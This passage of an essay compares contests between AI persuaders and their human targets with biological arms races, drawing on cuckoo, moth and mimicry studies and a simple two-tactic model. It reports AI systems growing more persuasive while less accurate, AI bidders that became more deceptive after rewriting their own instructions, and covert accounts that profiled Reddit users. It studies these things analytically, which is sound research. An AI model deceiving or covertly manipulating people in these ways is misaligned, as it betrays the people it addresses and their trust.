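All these numbers are hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a new tactic. A scammer can reword a fake bank message every day, but if people respond to any such message by ringing the number on their card, the new wording doesn't start a new period of exposure. A defence that covers a whole family of deceptions increases T, because only a tactic outside that family starts a new period.

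The formula also assumes that each defence eventually spreads. If people are better off without it, or never discover that they need it, D has no finite value and the exposure is permanent even if no new tactic appears. Publicising the defence faster would help if it were only slow to spread, but not if people are better off without it. Long exposure may also do little harm, since a tactic can be usable for months and hardly ever reach anyone.

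### How quickly AI persuaders improve

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* gives some idea of how much developers and operators can change an AI system's persuasiveness. Across three experiments, 76,977 British participants each talked with one of 19 AI systems about a political issue, and the researchers measured their opinions on a 100-point scale. Post-training, which shapes a system's behaviour after its initial training on text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and prompting, which changes only the system's instructions, by as much as 27 per cent.

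The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply asking the system to be persuasive. One successful form of post-training used a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. This made a small system that anyone can download about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, or more so. Making systems larger helped less, with ten times as much computing power in the initial training adding an estimated 1.59 points.

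Ordinary updates can also change how persuasive and accurate a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate was 12.5 points lower.

The same link appeared elsewhere in the experiments. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent, and the reward model reduced accuracy by 2.2 points in the open systems. But the false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one system to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, however, requiring accuracy greatly weakened the case for conspiracies. A policy position usually has some true evidence behind it, while a false conspiracy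 theory may have little.

A technique that works for one system may also fail for another. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave several newer systems the same instruction to use information. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, so the 27 per cent gain is not a general rule about prompting. The newer systems were already persuasive, though. On immigration, they moved opinion by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for a human campaign video, whereas an earlier study with an older system had found no significant difference.

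None of these experiments measures T. They mostly show systems getting better at one tactic, supplying many relevant claims. A defence that works against this tactic might keep working as the systems improve, just as a host that removes every odd-looking egg doesn't need a new defence when cuckoos become more numerous. The reward model is more worrying because it selects whatever reply it predicts will work, so it could in principle find tactics that nobody planned.

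### A contest between rival persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments in which skilled humans competed with AI to persuade other people. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, which was 4.6 points less than the AI systems did.

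The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 took part. In two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

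Slowing the AI down had a much clearer effect. It normally replied in under a second, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests its advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver in the time available.

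Eight hours of practice failed to make debaters significantly more persuasive, but this is very weak evidence about whether the same amount of practice would help the public resist AI persuasion. The debaters were competing with the AI to change the public's opinions. In the cuckoo analogy, they would be a second brood parasite competing for the same nests, and the public, who received no coaching, would be the hosts.

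Participants in the experiments rarely noticed inaccurate claims, but most of the persuasion wore off. Among those who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The participants may have heard opposing arguments, checked some of the claims or just forgotten the conversation, and only the first two would count as a defence. To find out whether training can strengthen a defence, researchers would have to give the coaching to the audience and then test that audience against both honest and misleading persuaders.

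## Working out whether the contest escalates, cycles or settles

AI persuaders have been improving, and their targets may learn to resist them. If both sides keep adapting, we can't predict the course of the contest just from how fast each one adapts. It may escalate, with each side adding to what it already has. It may cycle, with old tactics and defences coming back into use. Or it may settle, so that deception keeps succeeding at about the same rate, even if both sides go on changing.

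*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) reviews contests like this between species and argues that their course depends partly on what it takes to win. If a side wins by having more of something, such as poison or resistance to poison, both sides tend to escalate. If a parasite wins by matching its host, and a few genes control the match, the most common host type suffers most and becomes rarer, and another type takes its place. If many genes affect the match, the host can keep changing in new directions while the parasite evolves to match it.

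### Escalation between bats and moths

Bats find flying insects in the dark by calling and listening for the echoes, and moths have evolved ears that pick up those calls. *Ultrasonic predator–prey interactions in water* reports such ears in eight moth families. Moths that hear a bat can take evasive action, which raises their chance of survival by 40 to 50 per cent compared with earless species in the same area, according to *The anti-bat strategy of ultrasound absorption*.

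Some bats get around this by calling quietly. The barbastelle, a European bat, hunts with calls so faint that it can come close before a moth hears it. Many other bats also call more quietly late in an attack, but perhaps for a different reason. *Optimal Predator Risk Assessment by the Sonar-Jamming Arctiine Moth Bertholdia trigona* explains this as a way to keep the echo at a constant level as the bat closes in.

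Tiger moths also defend themselves by clicking back at bats. Some clicks warn the bat that the moth tastes bad, and others interfere with the bat's hearing. A bat judges distance by the time between its call and the echo. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes how a moth's dense clicking deceives the bat by corrupting this estimate, so that the bat goes through its whole capture routine in the wrong place.

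Fernández, Dowdy and Conner (2022), in *High duty cycle moth sounds jam bat echolocation*, tested how much clicking it takes to jam a bat. They let three big brown bats attack tethered wax moths while a speaker played altered recordings of a jamming tiger moth, with clicks filling between 0 and 46 per cent of the time. In silence, the bats caught 77 per cent of the moths. The odds of a catch fell by about 4 per cent for each extra percentage point of clicking, which implies a catch rate of roughly 35 per cent at the highest level if nothing else changed. The researchers found no threshold below which clicks wouldn't jam the bat, though they had expected one.

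The bats could partly compensate by lengthening the buzz of rapid calls they make at the end of an attack. They caught more moths when the buzz was longer. In failed attacks, the buzz was longer when the clicks were denser, while in successful attacks it tended to be long whatever the speaker played. But the evidence comes from only three bats, and bats also lengthen the buzz when they hunt close to vegetation. They may be using an existing skill to deal with the clicks, so the longer buzz isn't clear evidence that bats have evolved a further response to them.

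Escalation can also stop or go into reverse. Hearing uses energy, and some moths that no longer face bats have lost the ability to hear. Week and Nuismer (2021) note that theory predicts ever stronger attack and defence only if no outside pressure limits them.

Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory contest in which a bacterium became more resistant and a virus more infectious, until resistance became too much of a burden. After that, different types within each species kept replacing one another, but neither side grew stronger overall. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is a heavier burden, the same two species fluctuated in this way from the start.

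The closest thing to jamming in AI persuasion may be making more claims than people can check. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments already made too many for most people to check. If people used AI fact-checkers to keep up, persuaders could respond with even more claims, and the main limits on either side would be time and computing power.

### The chase between a mimic and its model

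Harmless mimics weaken the warning signal that protects the species they copy. That species does better if it evolves to look different, and the mimic does better if it changes to match. *Coevolutionary chase in two-species systems with applications to mimicry* (Gavrilets and Hastings, 1998) analyses when such a chase can continue. In its mathematical model, both species can evolve, each has two forms, and the success of a form depends on how common the forms are.

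One of the most important factors was how strongly the species affect each other compared with how strongly members of the same species affect each other. Warning colours show why this could matter. A poisonous butterfly with a new colour no longer resembles its mimics, but predators haven't yet learned to avoid that colour, so the butterfly might be safer looking like the rest of its species. If so, the poisonous species keeps its colour and the mimics evolve to match it. If the mimics do more harm than an unfamiliar colour would, the poisonous species can evolve a new colour, and the mimics then evolve towards that one.

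*Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational* (Norrström, Getz and Holmgren, 2007) simulated an evolutionary chase between predators and prey with a wider range of signals. Some prey were better defended than others, and each predator chose its prey with a small artificial neural network that could mutate.

The undefended prey evolved towards the signal of the well-defended prey, whose signal evolved away from theirs. The predators evolved too, and could still just tell the two apart. Then the well-defended prey reached the limit of the signals they could produce, and the undefended prey caught up. Predators could no longer tell them apart, so selection stopped maintaining the ability to discriminate, and mutations eroded it within some hundreds of generations. Eventually a few well-defended prey drifted or jumped to a new signal. Predators that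 could recognise this signal did better, and the cycle started again.

The simulation held only about 50 prey at a time and doesn't represent any particular species, so we can't infer much from it about timing in nature. But it shows how a target can lose a skill that has stopped being useful, and then lack it when it would be useful again. If AI-written messages become impossible to recognise by style, people will have no reason to keep paying attention to it, and they might then miss an obvious giveaway in a later system's writing.

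The evidence for cycles in nature comes mainly from parasites and disease. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* describes how a rare type of host spreads until the parasites that can exploit it become common and reduce its numbers. Brockhurst and colleagues report field evidence that parasites track common host types and then make them rarer. These parasites can infect their hosts without deceiving them, so this evidence supports the general mechanism better than it supports cycles in mimicry.

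### Fifty years of cuckoo finch eggs

In Zambia, the cuckoo finch also mimics the eggs of its host, the prinia. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, which helps prinias spot the mimics. More complex patterns should therefore benefit both birds, by making the cuckoo finch's eggs better copies and the prinia's eggs harder to copy.

Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, photographed 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs dating from 1970 to 2020. They scored each egg's complexity by combining six features, such as the number of markings and how much the markings vary in size. They weighted the features to best predict which foreign eggs prinias reject today.

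Complexity rose over time across the two species. Dixit and colleagues put the rise at 0.5 per cent, which appears to be an annual figure, since their comparison of older and recent eggs gives a rise of 16 per cent. Yet the cuckoo finch's eggs were hardly any better as copies. A statistical classifier that used only complexity did about as well on the recent eggs as on the older ones:

| | 1970–2002 | 2012–2020 |
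|---|---|---|
| Prinia eggs | 82 | 332 |
| Cuckoo finch eggs | 34 | 128 |
| Eggs assigned to the right species (guessing would give 50%) | 72% | 70% |
| 95% confidence interval | 63–80% | 61–78% |

The study is correlational, so it can't prove that either bird's eggs changed because the other's did. Something else may have favoured complex patterns in both. Dixit and colleagues argue against predators and climate as explanations. The main predators at the site are snakes, which rely mostly on smell and infrared, and a warmer climate should favour fewer markings because markings absorb heat. The rise in complexity also wasn't steady, perhaps because there were few eggs from some years.

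The results also don't rule out a gradual win for the parasite. The classifier comparison is consistent with anything from mimicry getting 10 percentage points worse to it getting 13 points better. The estimates suggest that complexity may be rising faster in cuckoo finch eggs than in prinia eggs, although the difference isn't statistically significant. Complexity is also only one of the features prinias may use to tell the eggs apart.

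Even so, a researcher who had measured only the cuckoo finch's eggs would have seen their mimicry improve for decades and might have predicted that the prinia would lose. Studies that measure only the growing skill of AI persuaders could mislead us in the same way, so we also need to know how people's responses are changing.

A mimicked species can move away from its mimics only if it can change its signal. *Evidence for a chemical arms race* (Castillo, Wurdack and colleagues, 2022) compared wasps whose nests are targeted by cuckoo wasps, which imitate their hosts' scent. Some hosts feed their young on beetles and can change their scent freely. Others store bees and wasps, and coat this prey with the same oily substances that produce their own scent. The coating keeps off mould, so a host that changed its scent could lose its stored food.

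By one measure, the beetle hunters' scents didn't overlap with their parasites' scents at all, while the bee and wasp hunters' scents overlapped somewhat with those of their parasites. We would expect this if only the beetle hunters could escape. But a second measure, average chemical distance, showed no difference between the two groups.

A bank resembles the beetle hunters in that it can change how it contacts customers when criminals copy its messages. An honest adviser has less freedom, because advice has to be clear and sound reasonable to be useful. The adviser can't abandon those qualities if an AI persuader copies them.

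### A model with two tactics

A simple model can show how speed affects a contest like this. Suppose deceivers have two tactics, A and B, and each target can guard against only one. Guarding against one tactic always stops it but never stops the other. Let x be the share of deceivers using A, and y the share of targets guarding against A.

Tactic A succeeds against a share 1 − y of targets, and B succeeds against a share y, so A's advantage over B is 1 − 2y. Guarding against A stops a share x of deceivers, and guarding against B stops 1 − x, so guarding against A has an advantage of 2x − 1. If both sides copy whatever is working, the shares change at the rates

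x′ = a x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

y′ = d y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

where a is the deceivers' speed and d is the targets' speed. The factors x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) make change slow when nearly everyone on a side is doing the same thing. Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, study an equivalent game in which senders can lie about a coin toss or tell the truth, and receivers can believe or disbelieve them.

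Suppose most deceivers use A and most targets guard against B. A is working, so more deceivers adopt it, but more targets also start guarding against it. Once over half of the targets guard against A, deceivers begin moving to B. When most deceivers use B, targets go back to guarding against B, and eventually A starts working again. The quantity [x(1 − x)]^d [y(1 − y)]^a stays constant, so the shares follow a closed loop around one half.

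For small loops, we can find the period by writing u = x − ½ and v = y − ½. The equations are then approximately u′ = −(a/2)v and v′ = (d/2)u. Combining them gives u″ = −(ad/4)u, a regular oscillation with a period of 4π/√(ad). If a and d are both 0.02 per day, a cycle takes about 628 days. If the deceivers become four times as fast, the cycle shortens to about 314 days.

Faster deceivers therefore speed up the cycle, but they don't succeed more often on average. At any moment, the share of deceptions that succeed is S = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, which we can rearrange as

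S − ½ = ½(2x − 1)(1 − 2y).

From the equation for y′, the rate of change of ln[y(1 − y)] is d(2x − 1)(1 − 2y), which equals 2d(S − ½). Since y returns to its starting value after each full cycle, ln[y(1 − y)] does too. S must therefore average ½ over a cycle, so deceivers succeed exactly half the time on average, whatever a and d are.

Fast deceivers switch to a tactic in large numbers while it works, so more of them are using it when targets start to guard against it. The figure of one half assumes perfect guards. If guards sometimes failed, the average would be higher, but it still wouldn't depend on speed, as long as no tactic or guard was always the better choice.

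These equations describe very large populations. In smaller ones, chance can eliminate a strategy. Vieira and Fontanari simulated populations with up to 1,000 players on each side and found that the cycles eventually ended. Being faster was a disadvantage, because the faster side tended to lose one of its strategies first. Players could only copy one another, so the lost strategy never came back, and the slower side could then settle on the best reply and win every round.

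### New tactics and broader defences

Deceivers benefit from speed if they can invent new tactics. Suppose a new tactic always works until a guard against it spreads, which leaves targets exposed a third of the time. If all deceivers use the new tactic while it works, and succeed half the time otherwise, their average success rate is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½, or two-thirds. Targets can bring this back towards one half by spreading new guards faster.

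Targets could do much better with a broad guard that works against both tactics. If each prevented deception is worth 1 and using the broad guard subtracts c per encounter, a target with the broad guard gets 1 − c. A target with a guard against only one tactic gets one half on average, with nothing subtracted. The broad guard therefore spreads if c is below one half, and deception rarely succeeds once most targets have it.

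This calculation assumes that every encounter is with a deceiver. If only a share p of them are, the broad guard is worth p − c and the single guard p/2, so the broad guard is better only when c is below p/2. With one deceptive encounter in ten, c must be below 0.05. As with egg rejection in Takasu's model, a broad guard may stop being worthwhile once most deceivers give up, so the contest could settle with a little deception remaining.

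The model also assumes that deceivers don't know which guard they are facing. An AI persuader might be able to work this out from a person's replies and then use the other tactic. Against people who each had one perfect guard, it would succeed every time, whatever everyone else was doing. The ability to adapt within a conversation would then be an advantage, as it may be for a drongo that changes its alarm call after a failed theft.

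### Simulations of evolving deception

Researchers have also simulated AI systems that revise their own strategies. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had information about its own strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4o acted both as the client, which saw only the bids, and as an auditor, which compared them with the facts. After a session, each bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

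All six systems won more contracts after this step and made deceptive claims in a larger share of their turns, even without permission to deceive. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and its share of deceptive turns rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Deceptive strategies also transferred well to nine unfamiliar scenarios, where versions of Gemini and Qwen steered towards deception won every contract, compared with 67 per cent for a version of Qwen steered towards honesty.

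Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which would mean that no rare alternative could spread once deception was common. A single revision can't show that, especially when the client never learns. Having a client that never learns is like setting d to zero in the two-tactic model, so that y never changes and deceivers move to whichever tactic beats the existing guards.

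Gemini also won every contract when steered towards honesty, although the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session. No people took part as clients, so the experiment shows what AI systems learn to tell another AI system, but not whether people would believe them or learn to resist.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest in which both sides improve, but the defender is the deceiver. The defender is a scambaiting agent, software that poses as a victim to get a scammer to reveal the bank accounts used to collect money. The scammer has to tell these fake victims from real ones. Satyam and colleagues calculated strategies for both sides and simulated 2,000 conversations at each level of mimicry and detection, both measured from 0 to 1.

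| What improves | Scammer's detection | Agent's mimicry | Agents that obtain account details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 22.9% |
| Mimicry only | 0 | 0.75 | 51.8% |
| Detection only | 0.75 | 0 | 8.7% |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.25 | 23.3% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.0% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.75 | 36.7% |

Satyam and colleagues describe the last three rows as both sides improving at the same pace, and conclude that the arms race favours the mimic. But mimicry scores higher than detection in each of those rows, which gives the agents an advantage. Even equal scores might not make the comparison fair, because raising mimicry by a quarter of its scale may be much easier than raising detection by a quarter of its scale. When detection was at its maximum and mimicry was at 0.5, only 8.7 per cent of agents obtained account details.

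The researchers tuned two of the scammer's costs using records of real scambaiting, but most of the other numbers are assumptions. The simulation involved no people or language models, so we can't use it to judge how well either would do. If its conclusion did apply to AI persuasion, that would be bad for people, because the persuader would usually be the mimic and people would be trying to detect it.

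### What would produce each course in AI persuasion

Different kinds of AI persuasion could follow different courses at the same time.

| Course | What would produce it | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | More of the same thing keeps working, and neither side reaches a limit | Persuaders make more claims, and people use more automated checking |
| Cycle | Guarding against one tactic means neglecting another | An old scam returns after people stop expecting it |
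| Chase | Honest parties change their signals and deceivers copy the changes | Banks redesign their messages and forgers follow |
| Settling | The two sides' improvements cancel out, or further defence isn't worth its cost | Tactics may keep changing, but about as many people fall for them |

To tell escalation, cycling and settling apart, researchers would need to follow tactics and defences together over several years. Gavrilets and Hastings similarly suggested tracking how common the different forms of mimicry are over time. A single survey wouldn't show whether a fall in one kind of scam was the end of it or one phase of a cycle.

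AI persuasion may also lack one thing that sustains natural cycles, the loss of tactics and defences that are no longer useful. In Norrström and colleagues' simulation, predators lost discrimination and had to evolve it again. But an operator can save every script that has worked, and developers can keep a spam filter's old rules when they add new ones.

In the two-tactic model, the loops shrink and both shares settle at one half if some deceivers keep trying both tactics from storage, however well each is doing. This adds m(½ − x) to the equation for x′, where m is the rate at which they do so. Storage would also remove the slower side's advantage in Vieira and Fontanari's simulations, because the faster side could bring back a strategy it had lost.

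A filter that keeps rules against both tactics could stop the cycle and provide broad protection, provided that its old rules don't block too many honest messages. People's own defences are harder to preserve, because people forget and newcomers have to learn from the beginning. If operators keep their old tactics while people lose their defences against them, a scam could come back as soon as enough people have stopped expecting it.

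Some stored tactics will go out of date. A perfect copy of a bank's old website is not much use after the bank redesigns its site, but a false claim that a relative is in trouble could work just as well in ten years.

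## Choosing defences other than closer inspection

Cuckoo finches lay their eggs in the nests of two small songbirds that share a habitat in Zambia, the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola. The cisticola reacts to much smaller differences between eggs, but the two hosts probably reject about the same share of cuckoo finch eggs. The prinia can rely on larger differences because each female's eggs look very different from those of other females, so most cuckoo finch eggs are a poor match for the eggs already in the nest.

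Other hosts keep parasites away from the nest or learn about them from neighbours. Similar defences are worth considering for people, because the audiences in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments hardly noticed when a larger share of a persuader's claims was false.

### Variable eggs or stricter inspection

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, measured ten features of each egg's colour and pattern and combined them into a score for how different any two eggs look. They then swapped eggs between nests of the same species and recorded which the birds threw out. They used the results to predict what would happen to real cuckoo finch eggs laid at random.

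| | Tawny-flanked prinia | Red-faced cisticola |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two eggs of the species | 0.651 | 0.381 |
| Difference that tends to trigger rejection | 0.467 | 0.283 |
| Average difference between host and cuckoo finch eggs | 0.625 | 0.471 |
| Predicted share of cuckoo finch eggs rejected | 49% | 52% |

The cisticola's last two figures are less certain, because they rest on only seven cuckoo finch eggs. The second row reflects both how well a bird can tell eggs apart and how much difference it tolerates. Prinias may see small differences clearly but tolerate them, because a stricter bird would throw out more of its own eggs. If so, having variable eggs lets prinias avoid rejecting their own and still reject about half of the parasite's.

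A third species at the site, the rattling cisticola, falls between the other two on both measures. Researchers have found no cuckoo finch eggs in 211 records of its breeding there. Spottiswoode and Stevens think it is probably a former host that escaped parasitism by combining the two defences.

Variable eggs can have drawbacks too. Some colours may be worse camouflage or give less protection from the sun. After people introduced village weavers to places without their usual cuckoo, the birds' eggs became less varied, which suggests that the variety has no net benefit when there is no cuckoo to defend against.

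### How signatures work

A signature is a feature that differs between individuals but stays consistent within each one. Suppose each host female lays one of k equally common types of egg and always rejects the other types. A cuckoo egg laid in a random nest then has a 1 in k chance of surviving.

Cuckoos can't improve on this by evolving the same range of types. If pᵢ is the share of hosts that lay type i, and qᵢ is the share of cuckoos that lay it, the chance of a match is

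p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ.

When all k types of host egg are equally common, every p equals 1/k. The sum is then 1/k whatever the cuckoos lay, because the q's add up to 1. Cuckoos do better only if some host types are more common than others. If half of the hosts lay one type, cuckoos that all lay that type succeed half the time. Hosts with rarer eggs then raise more young, which evens out the types again.

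The number of egg types can grow quickly if features vary independently. Three background colours, three sizes of marking and three densities of marking give 27 combinations, but only three if each colour always comes with the same markings. Consistency within a clutch also helps, because a bird whose own eggs vary has more trouble spotting a foreign one. Hosts may find it difficult to combine this consistency with variety between clutches. In two African bird families, *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* reports that parasitised species with more consistent clutches combined their egg features more predictably.

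### Near-perfect forgeries in drongo nests

The fork-tailed drongo steals food by raising false alarms, and African cuckoos deceive it in turn by laying eggs in its nests. A cuckoo's egg sometimes looks so much like a drongo's that people can't identify it until it hatches. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports cuckoo eggs in 17.3 per cent of the drongo nests studied in Zambia.

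The average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg differed by 0.12 units in hue and 0.56 in brightness, on a scale where birds can't see differences below 1. A statistical classifier that used several features of colour and pattern correctly identified 65 per cent of cuckoo eggs and 67 per cent of drongo eggs, where guessing would get 50 per cent. A similar classifier correctly identified 87 per cent of cuckoo finch eggs and 73 per cent of prinia eggs.

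Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo. The drongos rejected 76 of them, even though the researchers had chosen close matches where they could. With eggs chosen at random, the drongos would have accepted only about 10. The overall difference in pattern explained their decisions better than any single feature did, so a forgery could fail for a different reason in each nest. In six nests, the drongos mistakenly threw out one of their own eggs.

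Lund and colleagues then paired real cuckoo and drongo eggs at random 1,000 times and used the experiments to predict how often drongos would reject the cuckoo egg. The predicted rate was 93.7 per cent, but it fell to 35.9 per cent if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg. In the simple formula, an acceptance rate of 6.3 per cent corresponds to about 16 equally common types.

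The exact figures are uncertain because the sample included only 28 cuckoo eggs. The comparison also assumes that drongos would keep their present rejection rule if all their eggs looked alike, but they might well evolve a different one. Still, the gap between 36 and 94 per cent is large, and both figures are based on the same cuckoo eggs.

African cuckoos remain fairly common despite this strong defence. If a female lays 20 eggs a year, drongos would accept about 1.26 of them, and after losses to predators and other nest failures she would produce 0.25 young, compared with an estimated 5.4 for a common cuckoo. Their numbers may hold up because they live long enough to make up for producing so few young each year, or because birds keep arriving from areas where drongos are easier to fool.

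### When the cuckoo can choose the nest

The one-in-k result depends on the cuckoo laying without regard to the host's eggs. If she instead knows her own egg type and inspects n nests before choosing one, her chance of finding a match is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. With 16 types, that is 6 per cent for one nest, 48 per cent for 10 and 72 per cent for 20. If she can inspect enough nests, signatures hardly protect the hosts as a group.

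Cuckoo finches appear not to choose nests by egg type. Researchers disagree about whether common cuckoos do. Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012), in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals*, point out that a choosy parasite would have to know what its own eggs look like. Studies comparing nests with and without cuckoo eggs have had mixed results. Matching was better in parasitised nests of reed warblers and great reed warblers, but not in those of marsh warblers or Oriental reed warblers.

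The best experimental evidence that cuckoos choose which nests to lay in comes from Daurian redstarts in north-eastern China, which lay either blue or pink eggs. The local cuckoos lay pale blue eggs. For *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy* (2023), Zhang, Santema and colleagues put two dummy nests, one with blue eggs and one with pink, beside each of 134 active redstart nests. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups, and 20 of the 22 eggs were in nests with blue eggs.

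Wang and Liang (2023), in *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching, explains patterns of cuckoo parasitism*, object that the cuckoos may have laid at random. Redstarts with pink eggs reject cuckoo eggs more often, and they could have removed some between the evening and morning checks. The dummy nests partly answer this objection, because they had no owners to remove eggs. They held 11 cuckoo eggs among blue eggs and only one among pink eggs. But each was less than 50 centimetres from its neighbour, so a redstart from the active nest might have interfered.

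In *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness may explain variation in cuckoo egg-matching strategy*, Zhang and colleagues replied with video from two of the groups. In both, the cuckoo visited more than one nest before laying. One then laid among pink eggs, so the videos are better evidence that cuckoos inspect nests than that they choose well.

### Secrets that an AI persuader can't see

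People vary in what persuades them, which gives them some protection against a mass mailing, since an appeal to patriotism may win over one reader and put off the next. But much of that variation is visible in what people post and type, and the software behind the covert Reddit accounts used posting histories to guess people's age, politics and location. An AI system that makes such guesses can write a new message to suit each person, whereas a cuckoo can at best choose a nest that suits her egg.

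A human signature therefore has to depend on something the persuader can't see. Superb fairy-wrens provide a natural example. In *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*, Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012) found that mothers call to their eggs, and that the chicks later beg with calls that contain part of what they heard. When the researchers moved eggs between nests, the chicks' calls were more like their foster mothers' calls than their genetic mothers'. Adults responded more to the calls of chicks from their own nest than to those of other fairy-wrens or cuckoos.

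Yong (2012), in *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, explains why the cuckoo chick doesn't know the password. The mother fairy-wren sings about once every four minutes for the last week or so of incubation, and her chicks copy a single note, the password, which differs between broods. The cuckoo lays too late for her chick to learn it. Even with the password, fairy-wrens fail to desert many of the nests that hold a lone cuckoo chick.

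A family can do something similar by agreeing on a code word for emergencies. An AI system may be able to imitate a daughter's voice from recordings, but the recordings won't contain a word she has only said in private at home. The protection depends on when and where the family shares the word. The fairy-wren mother sings her password aloud, and it works because the cuckoo arrives after most of the lessons. A code word sent by email would give no protection against an AI system that can read the email. The family also has to ask for the word even when a caller is crying and says there is no time, and replace it once someone has said it to a stranger.

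A code word only verifies who is speaking, so it doesn't help against a chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory without pretending to be a relative. People can defend against this by checking the claim through a second channel, such as an official record, a doctor or a newspaper they already trust.

The second channel has to be independent of the first. If a persuader has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each of two unrelated sources, it has a 1 per cent chance of controlling both. If one source copies the other, the chance of controlling both stays at 10 per cent and checking the second source adds nothing. Two chatbots that search the same web pages may be close to this case.

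Cuckoo finches exploit a related weakness. The same female often lays more than one egg in a prinia's nest. *Repeated targeting of the same hosts by a brood parasite* reports that as the proportion of foreign eggs rises, prinias become less likely to reject them and need a bigger difference in appearance before rejecting one. Someone checking a false claim could be misled in a similar way by five accounts that repeat it, all run by one operator.

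### Keeping the persuader away from the nest

Reed warblers can avoid judging an egg by driving off the cuckoo before she lays. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences* (Thorogood and Davies, 2016) reports that mobbing cuckoos reduces the risk of parasitism fourfold at the most dangerous sites, where cuckoos can watch from trees and bushes.

Mobbing can injure the warblers and expose them to predators, according to the University of Cambridge. *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence* found that more intense defence by reed warblers was associated with more predation, which cancelled out the benefit. Yellow warblers showed no such increase. The noise may also attract cuckoos. In *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention of the brood parasitic common cuckoo*, researchers in Hungary compared cuckoo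 activity at 51 great reed warbler nests during two minutes of silence and two minutes of mobbing.

The human version is to limit who may start a conversation. A phone can silence callers who aren't in its owner's contacts, and a platform can make new accounts wait before they message strangers. These limits don't require anybody to judge an argument, so they should work equally well against clumsy and brilliant persuaders. But they need a way to identify the caller before the conversation starts, and they also shut out honest strangers, such as a hospital ringing from an unfamiliar number.

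Limits on unwanted contact are of little use against a persuader that a person chooses to consult. If someone asks an assistant which loan to take, these limits won't reveal that the assistant has a hidden sales objective. Protecting that person would require rules about what an assistant may promote and whom it works for.

Early defence also changes how much inspection is worthwhile. In the invented example from the discussion of false alarms, rejecting suspicious eggs was worthwhile only when cuckoos parasitised more than 14 per cent of nests. If mobbing cut parasitism from 20 per cent to 5, a host would do better to mob cuckoos and then accept every egg. People whose phones block nearly all fraudulent calls may likewise be right to be less suspicious of the calls they receive, but they will then be easier to deceive when a fraudster does get through.

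Where both defences are worth keeping, their effects can multiply. If one stops three-quarters of attempts and the other would stop half on its own, only one attempt in eight succeeds, provided that the second works equally well on attempts that got past the first. Thorogood and Davies found no sign that birds that mob cuckoos are more likely to reject eggs. Of 10 pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo, 2 rejected an egg, compared with 3 of the 8 pairs that didn't mob. With only 18 pairs, though, the experiment could easily have missed a link.

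### Learning from neighbours

A reed warbler that has never met a cuckoo can learn to attack one by watching other warblers do it. Davies and Welbergen (2009), in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, let warblers watch their neighbours mob either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot. The birds that saw a cuckoo mobbed became more aggressive towards cuckoos at their own nests, but not towards parrots. Watching neighbours mob a parrot did not change how warblers responded to either bird. The warblers seem to learn readily about real enemies without being easily misled into treating harmless birds as enemies.

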